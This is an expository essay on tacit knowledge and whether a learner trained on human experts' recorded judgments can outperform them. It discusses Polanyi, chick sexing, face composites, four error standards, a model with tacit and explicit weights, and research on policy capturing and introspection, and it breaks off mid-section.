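# Can a Learner Outperform Human Experts Whose Knowledge Is Tacit?

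## What tacit knowledge is and what it would mean to outperform an expert

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses to judge cases but cannot fully state. A radiologist who spots a tumour at a glance but struggles to say what gave it away is using tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that a person can set out as facts, rules or reasons, such as the contents of a radiology textbook.

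The distinction matters to anyone who trains a statistical model or an AI system (a "learner") on the recorded answers of human experts, such as diagnoses, prices or ratings. Experts may never put much of what they know into words. Whether a learner trained on their words can still know as much as they do, or more, depends on what "into words" means and on what counts as doing better.

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher. His starting point in *The Tacit Dimension* was that "we can know more than we can tell". In his stock example, we can pick a friend's face out of a million but usually cannot say how. The economist Cunningham (2017), in *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)*, gives the similar example of recognising a cousin, and adds the grammar we use to hear whether a sentence sounds right. "A leather old bag" sounds wrong to most English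 speakers, but few could state the rule for ordering adjectives.

Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. We can tell what we attend to, but we are unsure, or quite ignorant, of the things we rely on while attending to something else. Someone who greets a friend attends to the friend and relies on the spacing of the eyes, the set of the jaw and much else. Cunningham compares this to a blind man with a guide dog. The man feels which way the dog pulls and walks that way, but he does not know what the dog has seen, so he cannot say how much any one thing contributed to his turning left.

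Tacit and explicit knowledge are not sharply separated. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, argued that even a written rule is useless until somebody tacitly understands how to apply it, and that wholly explicit knowledge is therefore unthinkable. Even if this is true, we can still ask whether a given expert can state a particular part of her judgment.

### Unstated, or impossible to state?

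Calling an expert's knowledge tacit can mean that nobody has stated it yet, that the expert cannot state it, or that nobody ever could. Polanyi's slogan leaves this open. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical essay on later work in the field, points out that "cannot tell" might mean "cannot tell at any one time" or "cannot tell, ever". Evidence for one of these claims often does not support the next.

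Hatcheries want to separate male from female chicks on the first day, when the two look almost identical. Expert sexers do it quickly and reliably, and *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports their claim that in many cases they have no idea how. Yet at least part of the skill can be put into words. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) watched and interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical region on 18 pictures. They noticed that the small bump in that region was convex in males and flat or concave in females, and wrote this up as a one-page instruction. People with no experience of the job averaged 60.5% correct on the pictures before instruction and 84% after about a minute with the page. Others who took the test twice without the page went from 59.0% to 54.1%. Five professionals averaged 72%.

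The novices had not become chick sexers, since they had not learned to handle the birds, which is a skill in itself. They were also tested on pictures from a collection of rare and difficult types, while professionals work on live birds, where they have over 98% accuracy and can squeeze the bump to see its shape better. Still, the novices learned a good part of the visual skill from one sheet of paper, and none of the professionals recalled seeing such a diagram in training. Some professionals already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so they could explain more than their reputation suggests. Cunningham notes something similar in laboratory studies of unconscious learning, where subjects often turn out to be aware of the pattern when experimenters repeat a study and ask about it in a different way.

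Sometimes a skill can be stated as a rule, but the rule doesn't help the expert. Polanyi gives the rule for staying upright on a bicycle: for an angle of imbalance $\alpha$ at speed $v$, steer into a curve of radius $r$ proportional to $v^2/\alpha$. Nobody learns to ride by memorizing it. The sociologist Harry Collins remarked that a robot with fast reactions might manage to use the rule, and concluded that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that what a robot can do doesn't change what a human rider knows, or how she knows it. That seems right to me as a matter of definition, because whether knowledge is tacit depends on who holds it. When learning from an expert, it matters whether she herself can state what she knows, because if she can but hasn't yet, we can learn it by interviewing her.

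In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds by why it goes unsaid. Relational knowledge is what people could describe if someone took the trouble. Somatic knowledge is what our bodies can do but we cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective knowledge rests on social life, as with a master baker's sense of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says that relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason": someone is keeping a secret, or doesn't realize that you need the information. He thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that they cannot do so with collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee". This division roughly matches the three meanings above. But Collins adds that the kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who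 has them, so an expert who feels unable to explain her knowledge cannot reliably tell from that feeling which kind it is.

### Recognising without producing

People can often recognise something they can neither describe nor make. Even with single words, they are better at saying whether they have seen a word before than at recalling it unprompted.

In a more consequential case from police work, a witness who would recognize an offender's face has to help produce a picture of it. In the traditional method, the witness describes the face, and an operator assembles a likeness from separate eyes, noses and mouths, which the witness then corrects. When the witness does this a day or two after seeing the face, other people correctly name only about 5% of the resulting pictures. With a newer system, EvoFIT, the witness picks the closest matches from an array of faces. The software "breeds" the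 chosen faces together to produce a new array, and the witness picks again until a likeness emerges. *A Decade of Evolving Composite Techniques* (Frowd, Erickson and colleagues, 2015) pooled 23 studies and found EvoFIT's pictures more than four times as identifiable as those from traditional feature systems or sketch artists.

Several of the authors had worked on EvoFIT, which is a reason for caution. The comparison also doesn't isolate recognition, because the older systems also let witnesses choose features within a whole face, and part of EvoFIT's advantage comes from hiding the hair. The average naming rate was 25% in a study that blurred the hair and other outer features, and 45% in one that left them out until the end. Even so, a witness using EvoFIT mostly supplies judgments while the software does the drawing, and the resulting picture contains information about the face that the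 witness's description left out.

### What an expert can leave on record

Consider a doctor with a long career behind her. She leaves diagnoses, which are judgments on cases. She leaves teaching notes, in which she states rules and gives reasons. She leaves finished work, such as her letters to patients. And she leaves the marks she gave to trainees' letters, which are ratings of other people's work. (A comparison, "this letter is better than that one", belongs with the ratings.)

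A rating is also a judgment on a case, where the case is a piece of work. It deserves separate treatment because the doctor may be able to tell an excellent letter from a good one without being able to write the excellent one, so her ratings may reveal knowledge that her own letters don't. Cunningham (2023) argues in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that tacit knowledge is the main reason a language model trained on how people rate text differs from one trained on how people write it.

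Only the teaching notes require the doctor to state her knowledge. She can write down her diagnosis, "pneumonia", but not how she reached it. A written answer is therefore explicit even when the knowledge behind it is tacit. The argument that a learner trained on words can acquire only explicit knowledge confuses the answer with the knowledge behind it. A chick sexer who puts a bird in the left-hand tray has also given an answer that anyone can record, whether or not he can describe the bump.

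A single answer from a doctor reveals very little of her tacit knowledge, because a diagnosis of "pneumonia" for one patient fits countless ways of diagnosing pneumonia. Thousands of her answers, on patients who differ in many respects, fit far fewer, so a learner can begin to predict what she would say about the next patient. Accurate predictions can be useful even if the learner hasn't identified the rule she uses. Infinitely many rules fit any pattern of behaviour, which is why the philosopher W. V. O. Quine objected to talk of unconsciously known rules.

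The record must also contain whatever the expert was responding to. If she noticed the patient's breathing but the file holds only blood results, a learner can't recover that information, however many of her diagnoses it is given.

### Four standards for outperforming

Suppose a learner has these answers and gives its own. To say that it outperforms the experts, one has to say which experts, and how to combine them. Cunningham sets out four standards. Let $q$ be a question, $a(q)$ the correct answer, $\hat a_i(q)$ the answer of expert $i$ out of $m$ experts, and $\bar a(q)$ the learner's answer. $E$ is the average over questions. Error means squared error, so one large miss costs more than several small ones. The learner's error is

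$$L = E\big[(a(q)-\bar a(q))^2\big]$$

and it may be no larger than any of the following:

- **The average error of the experts** (Cunningham's "weak" standard): $L \le \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m E\big[(a(q)-\hat a_i(q))^2\big]$. The learner does at least as well as an expert drawn at random.
- **The error of the experts' averaged answer** ("medium"): $L \le E\big[\big(a(q)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \hat a_i(q)\big)^2\big]$. Here the experts pool their answers first.
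- **The error of the best single expert** ("strong"): $L \le \min_i E\big[(a(q)-\hat a_i(q))^2\big]$. The same expert has to answer every question.
- **The error of the best expert on each question** ("super-strong"): $L \le E\big[\min_i (a(q)-\hat a_i(q))^2\big]$. The learner competes with whichever expert came closest each time.

These formulas correct two mistakes in Cunningham's printed versions. The printed averages divide by the wrong number, and the printed formula for the best expert on each question takes the minimum error before squaring, so a large negative error would count as the best.

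A learner can meet one of the standards without meeting another. In an invented example, two dealers and a learner each estimate what three antique chairs will sell for at auction.

| | Price fetched | Dealer A | Dealer B | Dealers' average | Nearer dealer | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair 1 | 20 | 21 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 18 |
| Chair 2 | 40 | 45 | 41 | 43 | 41 | 44 |
| Chair 3 | 30 | 32 | 28 | 30 | 32 or 28 | 32 |
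| Mean squared error | | 10 | 18 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The learner's error is 8. The dealers' errors average 14, so the learner beats a dealer picked at random, and it also beats Dealer A, the better of the two. But averaging the two dealers' estimates gives an error of only 6, and the learner does much worse than whichever dealer is closer on each chair. The claim that the learner "outperforms the best expert" would be true here, but it shouldn't persuade a buyer who can consult both dealers to use the learner instead.

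A learner that beats the averaged answer also beats the experts' average error, because under squared error the average of several answers is never worse than those answers are on average. Cunningham points out that the averaged answer can be better or worse than the best single expert, since pooling helps when experts err in opposite directions and hurts when one good expert is among many bad ones. Meeting the "super-strong" standard doesn't guarantee meeting all the others either. On the third chair, the two dealers miss by 2 in opposite directions, so their average is exactly right. A learner that answered 31 would beat both dealers on that chair but lose to their average.

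Matching the best expert on each question is usually very hard because nobody knows in advance which expert will be best. Cunningham considers this the most interesting standard, and thinks learners can easily meet the other three by averaging out noise and combining specialists.

With only one expert, all four standards are the same, and a learner that copies her perfectly can only tie with her. But each standard compares answers to questions that somebody has already chosen. Suppose a copywriter can rate any slogan accurately when she sees it, and a learner reproduces her ratings exactly. If each is then asked for the slogan that would get the highest rating, the learner can score a million candidates, while the copywriter has to work from her ideas about what makes a slogan good, which may be wrong. Cunningham makes a similar observation about faces. Someone who recognizes her cousin at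 sight may not be able to say whether a drawing would look more like him with bigger nostrils.

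## A model with two sets of weights

The copywriter who rates any slogan accurately, but has to plan one from her own ideas about slogans, fits a small model in Cunningham's 2023 essay. He describes a question by a list of $p$ attributes. Each attribute $q_i$ takes the value $+1$ if the question has it and $-1$ if it doesn't. Each attribute also has a weight $w_i$, and the correct answer is the weighted sum

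$$a(q) = q'w = \sum_{i=1}^{p} q_i w_i .$$

An attribute with a positive weight raises the answer when present and lowers it by the same amount when absent. The question can be an artefact, such as a slogan, and the answer a property of it, such as how persuasive it is.

The expert in the model has two sets of weights. She judges each case she meets with her tacit weights $w_T$, but when asked how she judges, she can report only her explicit weights $w_E$. She also has to plan with $w_E$, because planning means comparing slogans that nobody has written yet, and she has no reaction to those.

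For simplicity, Cunningham assumes that the expert's tacit weights are perfect and her explicit weights are imperfect. The printed formulas set both equal to $w$. This must be a mistake, because an expert whose explicit weights were exact could plan as well as she judges, and there would be nothing for the model to explain. The formulas should read $w_T = w$ and $w_E \neq w$.

Assuming perfect tacit weights is generous. Elsewhere in the same essay, the human has seen far fewer cases than there are weights to learn, and so never learns them all. If the copywriter's tacit weights are wrong, the argument still shows how to find the slogan she would rate highest, but that slogan may not sell best. Assuming a single expert who makes no errors does have an advantage, because the result then doesn't depend on averaging out mistakes or combining different specialists, which *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*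 (2025) describes as ways an imitator can beat its sources.

### What a wrong sign costs

Each term in the sum is at most $|w_i|$, the size of the weight, and equals it when $q_i$ has the same sign as $w_i$. The best question therefore has every attribute whose weight is positive and none whose weight is negative, and its answer is $\sum_i |w_i|$.

The expert follows the same procedure with the weights she can report. Wherever $w_E$ has the right sign, she makes the right choice. Wherever it has the wrong sign, she gets $-|w_i|$ when she could have had $+|w_i|$. If $q_E$ is the question she plans and $M$ is the set of attributes whose sign she has wrong, then

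$$a(q_E) = \sum_{i} |w_i| \; - \; 2\sum_{i \in M} |w_i| .$$

In an invented example, the copywriter judges slogans on four attributes, with $w = (3, 2, -2, 1)$ and $w_E = (3, -1, -1, 1)$. She believes that rhyme, the second attribute, makes a slogan worse, but in practice she rates rhyming slogans higher.

| Attribute | Tacit weight | Explicit weight | Slogan she plans | Best slogan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
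| Names the product | 3 | 3 | yes | yes |
| Rhymes | 2 | −1 | no | yes |
| Runs to more than six words | −2 | −1 | no | no |
| Addresses the reader as "you" | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Her rating on seeing it | | | 4 | 8 |
| Score under her stated rule | | | 6 | 4 |

She leaves out the rhyme and gets a slogan worth 4 when she could have written one worth 8. The shortfall is twice the weight on rhyme. Her rule also ranks the two slogans in the wrong order. If a colleague listed the attributes of the best slogan to her, she would prefer her own, but if he showed her the slogan itself, she would give it an 8.

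She also underestimates the effect of length, stating its weight as −1 when it is really −2. Her slogan is no worse for this, because she still keeps it short. In this model, only the signs of the weights matter for planning, but their sizes matter for predicting her ratings, so a rule can be good for one purpose and poor for the other. Suppose two more copywriters have the same tacit weights. One states every weight at half its real size. Over all sixteen possible slogans, her rule predicts her own ratings with a mean squared error of 4.5, but she still plans the perfect slogan. The other states every weight exactly, except that she thinks addressing the reader hurts when it helps. Her rule has a slightly smaller error, 4, but the slogan she plans scores 2 points below the perfect one.

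An expert may also have failed to notice an attribute, which gives it an explicit weight of zero. She will then include it or leave it out for unrelated reasons. If she is equally likely to do either, she loses $|w_i|$ on average, because half the time she chooses wrongly and loses $2|w_i|$. An expert who had noticed none of the attributes would plan slogans worth 0 on average, the same as slogans picked at random.

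### Two learners, one expert

Suppose two learners study the copywriter. The first learns from the ratings she gives to slogans on sight. With enough ratings, it recovers $(3, 2, -2, 1)$, checks all sixteen combinations and picks the one worth 8. The second learns from ratings she works out with her stated rule, perhaps because her employer asked her to add up points on a scoring sheet. It recovers $(3, -1, -1, 1)$ and picks the slogan she would have planned herself, which is worth 4.

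Her numbers are both learners' only source of information about slogans. The difference comes from how she arrived at them. If she rates first and then fills in the sheet to match, the record contains her tacit weights. If she fills in the sheet honestly and bases her rating on it, the record contains her explicit ones. A reader of the file could not tell the two records apart. In a setting closer to practice, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk et al., 2026) found that novice maths tutors came closer to expert scores with guidance that a language model had drawn from experts' recorded replies than with guidance that experts had given in interviews.

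The first learner is a perfect copy of the copywriter, so it only ties with her on slogans that somebody else has chosen. The second learner does worse than she does, with a mean squared error of 10 over the sixteen slogans. Always answering 0 would give an error of 18, so her stated rule is still quite informative. A test that only compared answers to given questions would show a tie between the copywriter and the first learner, even though one of them can produce a slogan twice as good as the other's.

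### What her answers have to cover

A learner sees the copywriter's ratings and must infer the weights from them. There are $p$ unknown weights, and each rated slogan gives one equation. So $p$ ratings are enough if the slogans are independent, meaning that no slogan's list of $+1$s and $-1$s is a weighted sum of the other lists.

Suppose she gives a rating of 4 to a slogan with all four attributes. She rates the same slogan −2 without the product name, 0 without the rhyme, and 8 when it is cut to six words. Removing an attribute changes the rating by twice that attribute's weight, so the first three weights are 3, 2 and −2. All four weights must add up to the original rating of 4, so the fourth is 1. These four ratings determine how she would rate the other twelve slogans.

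Cunningham (2015), in *Hierarchical Aggregation of Information and Decision-Making*, states the general condition for a closely related model. He adds that a learner can recover one weight, even when it cannot recover the rest, if two of the cases differ only in that weight's attribute.

Real collections of slogans are rarely so obliging, because attributes tend to occur together. Suppose every rhyming slogan in the record is also long, and every slogan without a rhyme is short. Then $q_2$ and $q_3$ are always equal, and together they contribute

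$$q_2 w_2 + q_3 w_3 = q_2 (w_2 + w_3) = q_2 (2 - 2) = 0 .$$

Rhyme and length now appear to make no difference. The true weights fit the record perfectly, but so do $(3, 0, 0, 1)$ and $(3, -5, 5, 1)$. The learner in Cunningham's 2023 model assumes, before seeing any data, that all the weights come from the same bell curve centred on zero, so it would split the sum of the rhyme and length weights evenly and set each to 0.

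Asked for the best slogan, this learner would name the product and address the reader, but it would have no reason to prefer any combination of rhyme and length, because it predicts a rating of 4 for all four. The copywriter would give a short rhyming slogan 8, a long one without a rhyme 0, and the other two 4. If the learner picks at random, it gets 4 on average, which is what she would have got from her own plan. Checking its predictions on more slogans like those it learned from wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would predict those ratings perfectly.

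A single rating of a short rhyming slogan would settle the matter, if she has a real opinion about one. She might not. *Biases and Implicit Knowledge* (Cunningham, 2013) gives the example of two baseball cards that only ever appear in the same packet. Someone who sees packets and their values can learn what the pair is worth but not what each card is worth. Likewise, if the copywriter has never come across a short rhyming slogan, her experience can't have taught her separate weights for rhyme and length. She would still give a rating if asked, but she would be guessing, and the learner would treat her guess as knowledge.

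### Could the expert run the search herself?

The first learner reaches 8 using only the copywriter's own judgments. She can consult those judgments whenever she likes, so it isn't obvious why she needs the learner.

Suppose she writes the slogan she planned and reads it back. Her rule led her to expect a 6, but it strikes her as a 4. She then writes four variants, each changing one attribute of the original. Removing the product name lowers the score to −2, adding a rhyme raises it to 8, making the slogan longer lowers it to 0, and removing "you" lowers it to 2. Only the rhyme helped, so she keeps it and has the best slogan after five judgments.

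In general she needs $p + 1$ judgments, one for the slogan she starts with and one for each attribute she flips. (With some arithmetic she could use only $p$ judgments, as in the four ratings that revealed the weights, but flipping requires no arithmetic and works even if the same unknown constant is added to all her ratings.) With 20 attributes she needs 21 judgments, which would take three and a half minutes at ten seconds each.

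This is a serious objection to the argument as Cunningham first sets it out. When effects add up and the expert's judgments contain no noise, she can recover her tacit knowledge with a few minutes' work. The formula for her loss is correct, but it applies to an expert who plans once, on paper, and never looks at a draft, whereas real copywriters write drafts and read them.

The method depends on each attribute having the same effect whatever the others are. Cunningham suggests an extension in which attributes can also work in pairs, $a = q'Wq$, where $W$ is a table with a weight for each pair. (The printed formula has a second $a$ where the second $q$ should be.) Suppose a plain slogan scores 5. Adding only a rhyme makes it sound trite and lowers the score to 3. Adding only a joke makes it fall flat and also lowers the score to 3. Adding both raises the score to 9. A copywriter who changes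 one thing at a time will reject both changes and stay at 5.

If any combination of attributes might behave unlike all the others, she must judge every combination to be sure which is best. There are $2^p$ combinations, or 1,048,576 for 20 attributes. At ten seconds each, judging them all takes about 2,900 hours, compared with three and a half minutes when the effects add up.

Interactions this irregular would defeat the learner too. If a slogan's rating can be unrelated to those of its neighbours, the learner can't predict it from them, and somebody would have to collect a million ratings to train it. A learner can help only if the interactions follow some pattern, such as when attributes interact only in pairs. Twenty attributes make 190 pairs, so with the 20 single weights and a constant there are 211 numbers to learn. Without noise, 211 well-chosen ratings would determine them all, and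 the copywriter could supply those in about 35 minutes. A computer could then score all 1,048,576 combinations almost instantly. The copywriter would have supplied all the information the computer used, but she couldn't do the sums in her head.

So the learner's advantage grows with the interactions until they become too irregular to learn. It also grows with the time each human judgment takes. Judging a letter or a recipe takes longer than ten seconds, and somebody has to write the letter or cook the dish first. Even quick judgments add up when there are enough candidates. Cunningham points out that most people struggle to say whether any English word has five vowels in a row, but see at once that "queueing" does. Nobody wants to check the whole dictionary, but a computer with a word list can do it in a moment.

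There are also more mundane obstacles to doing it by hand:

- **She has to know what to flip.** The model supplies her with a list of attributes. A chick sexer who couldn't say what he was looking at would have had no such list, and so couldn't have varied the shape of the bump on purpose. (The learner needs the attributes in its data too, but a photograph contains many that nobody has named.)
- **She has to be able to make the variant.** A witness can't draw the offender's face with slightly wider eyes. EvoFIT gets round this by producing the faces for her, which shows that a person with a supply of variants can search by recognition without any model of her judgment.
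- **Her answers may be too coarse.** If she only sorts slogans into usable (above zero) and unusable, then both her draft at 4 and the rhyming version at 8 are usable, and she sees no effect from the one change that matters.
- **Her ratings may wobble.** If each one varies by about 2 points from one occasion to the next (a standard deviation of 2), then a single test of "you", which is worth a difference of 2, will point the wrong way about one time in four. She would have to repeat the weaker comparisons.

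So the learner's advantage is easy access to a judgment that the expert already has. This is a weaker claim than saying that the expert cannot reach her tacit knowledge at all. It also means that the advantage varies between tasks. A learner would add little for someone tuning a few independent settings with instant feedback, and much more for someone composing an image from thousands of elements that affect one another.

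### Why an expert would have two sets of weights

The 2023 model assumes that the two sets of weights differ, but Cunningham's earlier papers give a reason why they might. In the 2013 paper, one mental system makes automatic judgments using knowledge that only it holds. Conscious thought has access to the resulting judgment but not to the knowledge behind it.

He gives the example of an auction of baseball card packets that you attend with your sister. She remembers what every card is worth but can't tell a real card from a fake. You can spot the fakes, but you remember values poorly. Your sister tells you the total value of each packet as if every card in it were genuine, but never the value of an individual card.

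If every card is genuine, you can repeat your sister's figure. If one is a fake, you have to guess how much to subtract for it, so your bid will depend partly on what that card would be worth if it were genuine. Cunningham shows more generally that such errors arise only when your knowledge and hers interact. If she knew about half of the cards, you knew about the other half, and neither of you needed the other's knowledge to interpret your own, you could add your figure to hers without losing any accuracy.

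The same arrangement explains why the copywriter can rate slogans but can't plan them. She can use her automatic reaction to rate a slogan in front of her, but to plan one she needs the separate weights. In Cunningham's example, you have to choose three cards worth exactly \$100 without your sister's help. You pick three that add up to \$100 by your own estimates, but when you show her the packet, her figure is likely to change your mind about its value.

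The 2013 paper also has a formula for how you would form those estimates. Suppose you expect two cards to be worth \$20 and \$30, and you are equally unsure about both. Your sister says the packet is worth \$70, which is \$20 more than you expected. You can't tell which card accounts for the difference, so you divide it evenly and revise your estimates to \$30 and \$40. If you had been less sure about one card, you would have raised its estimate more. If the cards are really worth \$20 and \$50, your total is now right, but you overvalue the first card and undervalue the second. In this account, explicit weights are conscious guesses about one's own automatic judgments, inferred from hearing many totals.

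So the guesses should improve with experience. Once you have heard totals for as many independent packets as there are cards, you can work out the value of every card, just as a learner can recover $p$ weights from $p$ independent answers. An expert who has seen thousands of cases should therefore know her own weights very well. Cunningham answers that so many characteristics may influence an automatic judgment that she could never realistically work them all out consciously, and that noise would stop the errors from disappearing completely. Memory is probably another obstacle. His result requires the person to recall the earlier cases and her reactions to them, which he thinks is most natural in experiments where the decisions follow each other quickly. Few doctors could do this for last year's patients. A learner with a complete record is solving the same problem as the expert's conscious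 mind, but with all the data.

Somebody else could also solve it. In the 2015 paper, Cunningham observes that people who are more aware of these hidden associations would be economically valuable, because they could choose characteristics that evoke high valuations. He is thinking of marketers, and uses the idea to explain advertising that conveys no information about the product. A learner that picks the highest-rated slogan does the same thing as these marketers. But a product can be valued highly without being good, and the person might, on reflection, reject the association that produced the valuation.

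People do sometimes reject such associations when they can see their effect, which complicates the copywriter's experiment on herself. Cunningham describes a study by Mazar and colleagues in which people stated the most they would pay for a mug. The experimenters would draw the price at random from one of two distributions, one with a 50% chance of \$0 and the other with a 50% chance of \$10. The distribution shouldn't affect what a mug is worth to anyone. Yet even when people had seen both distributions and knew that theirs had been chosen by a coin flip, those with the low one bid \$2.42 on average and those with the high one \$5.08. When people had to enter a bid for each distribution, the averages were \$3.09 and \$3.38.

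Something similar could happen to a copywriter who thinks rhyme is a gimmick. If she compares the rhyming and unrhymed versions side by side, she may notice that they differ only in rhyme and rate them equally, even though on different days she would have given the rhyming one an 8 and the other a 4. These ratings would then hide the weight she was trying to discover. Whether she is right to overrule herself depends on whether rhyme sells, which her ratings don't measure.

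Cunningham (2024), in *Bloodhounds and Bulldogs*, calls the arrangement "encapsulated inference" and predicts that people will often be wrong about how their own judgments would change in a hypothetical case. For example, someone might ask whether you would value a whisky differently if it had another price tag, or whether you would think differently of a female candidate if she were a man. Your automatic judgment responds to the bottle in front of you, but you have to imagine the other price, so you can only answer from your explicit weights. Cunningham recommends asking yourself variations on the same question to get more out of your instincts. For the copywriter, this means it would be better to show her the line with a rhyme than to ask whether a rhyme would improve it.

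Cunningham ran one small test of this kind, which he reports in the 2015 paper. Fog makes objects look further away, because we take blur as a sign of distance. In an experiment by Cavallo and colleagues, vehicles seemed 60% more distant in fog on average. When Cunningham asked 40 people online how fog affects the way cars look, half gave the right answer, 37% said that it makes no difference, and 13% said that it makes cars seem closer. The sample was small and the respondents weren't experts in anything relevant, so the survey is weak evidence of how well a radiologist or a copywriter would do. But fog is familiar to most people and has a large effect on them, and half of this group still didn't know what that effect was.

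## Measuring how much of an expert's knowledge is tacit

The cheapest way to measure tacit knowledge uses judgments that an expert has already made. A researcher lists the attributes of each case and finds the weighted sum that best reproduces her judgments:

$$\hat a(q) = b_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{p} b_i q_i .$$

Here $b_0$ is a constant and each $b_i$ is an estimate of one of her tacit weights. The researcher then asks her how much weight she thinks she gives each attribute, and compares her answers with the estimates. Psychologists call the fitting step "policy capturing", and the lens model equation extends it to cases where someone knows the true answers.

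In an early application, Slovic (*Analyzing the Expert Judge*, 1968) had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks using 11 factors from Standard & Poor's reports. Each broker's use of one factor depended substantially on the others, which a plain weighted sum can't represent. Cunningham reports that *Analyzing the use of information in investment decision making* (Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, 1972) found a correlation of only 0.34 between the importance stockbrokers said they gave each factor and its actual influence on their decisions. Slovic and colleagues asked readers to treat the experiment as "a methodological illustration" because their sample of people and cases was limited, but people often quote the result as evidence that experts don't know how they make decisions.

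A correlation of 0.34 is also hard to interpret, because the correlation between tacit and explicit weights is a poor guide to how well an expert can plan. The copywriter's weights correlate at 0.64, yet her mistake about rhyme halved the value of the slogan she planned. An expert with tacit weights of $(3, 2, 2, 1)$ who states them as $(1, 2, 2, 3)$ has a correlation of −1, the lowest possible, but still plans the perfect slogan because every stated weight has the right sign.

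### Stating a policy and recognising it

An expert may know what she does but be bad at stating in numbers how much each factor matters to her. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, Reilly and Doherty (1992) tested whether people could recognise their own policy in a set of fitted policies. Many could, although they couldn't have stated it accurately. These people had some access to their own weights, which they would have seemed to lack if asked only for numbers.

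In a recognition test reported in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from among their colleagues'. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated themselves than the ones researchers had fitted to their decisions. If a doctor is no better at recognising the policy she stated, her failure to recognise the fitted one is poor evidence that she follows it without being aware of it.

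*Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes self-insight studies as comparing two estimates of how much weight a judge gives each piece of information, one that a researcher infers from the judge's judgments and one that the judge reports when asked. A mismatch could come from an error in either estimate. For example, a doctor who stops reading as soon as she sees a history of heart disease gives cholesterol no weight for some patients and a great deal for others. If she has to report a single weight for cholesterol, her answer will misdescribe how she makes judgments.

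Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* separated people whose stated policies were close to a plain weighted sum from those whose policies involved combinations of attributes. For the first group, predictions from their stated weights agreed closely with predictions from the fitted weights.

### The dispute over introspection

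The best-known argument that people lack insight into their judgments comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In 1977 they reviewed experiments in which an apparently irrelevant factor changed people's decisions. As Cunningham recounts, they concluded that people sometimes don't notice the factor, sometimes don't notice their own response, and sometimes notice both without seeing that one affected the other. Arthur Reber's "artificial grammar" experiments also suggest that people lack this insight. His subjects learned by trial and error to sort strings of letters into two categories according to a hidden rule. They became very good at it, but when he asked how they did it, they often said they didn't know or gave rules that didn't match their performance.

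Ben Newell and David Shanks criticised much of this literature in a 2014 review. Cunningham says they gave strong arguments that many of the findings are hard to replicate or depend on delicate interpretations. One common weakness is that the test of awareness is less sensitive than the test of learning. For example, a subject in Reber's experiment might notice only that strings ending in X usually belong in the left-hand pile. That might be enough to sort 65% of all the strings correctly, but if asked for the rule, she may truthfully say she doesn't know it. Her partial knowledge improves her sorting score but doesn't show up in the interview, so she appears to have unconscious knowledge when she has an incomplete conscious rule.

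Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tried to measure awareness more fairly. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, which differed on nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and which shortcuts they had used, such as looking only at the most important attribute. The researchers fitted several decision methods to each person's choices, rather than assuming that everyone added up weighted attributes, and found that only about 40% of people used the full weighted sum.

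On average, a person's stated and fitted weights correlated at 0.80 in one version of the homes study and 0.86 in another. The average was 0.57 when people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. About half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which makes a high correlation easy to get, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination of shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

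Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer, whom they paid for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were 0.17 lower than the participants' own for homes and 0.25 lower for films. So people didn't work out their weights only by looking back at their choices, as a stranger could. The results also surprised specialists. A group of 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the homes study, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

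This is good evidence against the claim that people generally don't know why they choose as they do, but it is less informative about a radiologist. The attributes were named on the screen, people had made the choices only minutes earlier, and the experimenters had told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. An expert whose skill depends on something nobody has named can't report how much weight she gives it, however good her introspection is.

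Other experiments find a gap even when there is a known right answer. In *Ingredients of intuitive regression*, the experimenter fixed how closely two quantities were related, and people learned to predict one from the other. The weights implied by their predictions were more accurate than the weights they stated.

### Asking what would change

In a test that takes somewhat more work, the expert predicts her own judgment. Cunningham suggests questions such as whether you would still like a painting if it had another artist's name on it. The researcher writes down the prediction, later shows her the changed item, and compares her actual judgment with the prediction. The survey about cars in fog was a rough version of this test that used other people's judgments as the correct answer.

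In this test, the expert predicts how one change to one item would move her judgment. A planner needs to know the direction of that movement, and the test gives it directly, without assuming that the effects of attributes add up. The drawback is that somebody has to make the changed item and the expert has to judge it, ideally on another day and mixed in with other work so that she doesn't remember the original. Noise in her ratings adds to the work because she has to judge more items. If the noise in the copywriter's ratings has a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of about 2.8. She would need to rate eight pairs of slogans to measure the 2-point effect of addressing the reader as "you" with a standard error of even 1 point.

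The researcher also has to describe the change without showing it. If he reads the copywriter a rhyming version when he asks for her prediction, she will react to that version instead of predicting.

### Judging items alone and side by side

In *Implicit Preferences Inferred from Choice*, Cunningham and the economist Jon de Quidt developed a test that doesn't require people to describe themselves. It looks for a particular inconsistency in their choices. Suppose a manager has an automatic preference for male candidates but consciously wants to treat men and women alike. If she sees two CVs that differ only in the candidate's sex, she recognizes what is being compared and declares a tie. But if she compares a man with a PhD to a woman with an MBA, she feels drawn to the man and can't tell how much of that is due to his degree.

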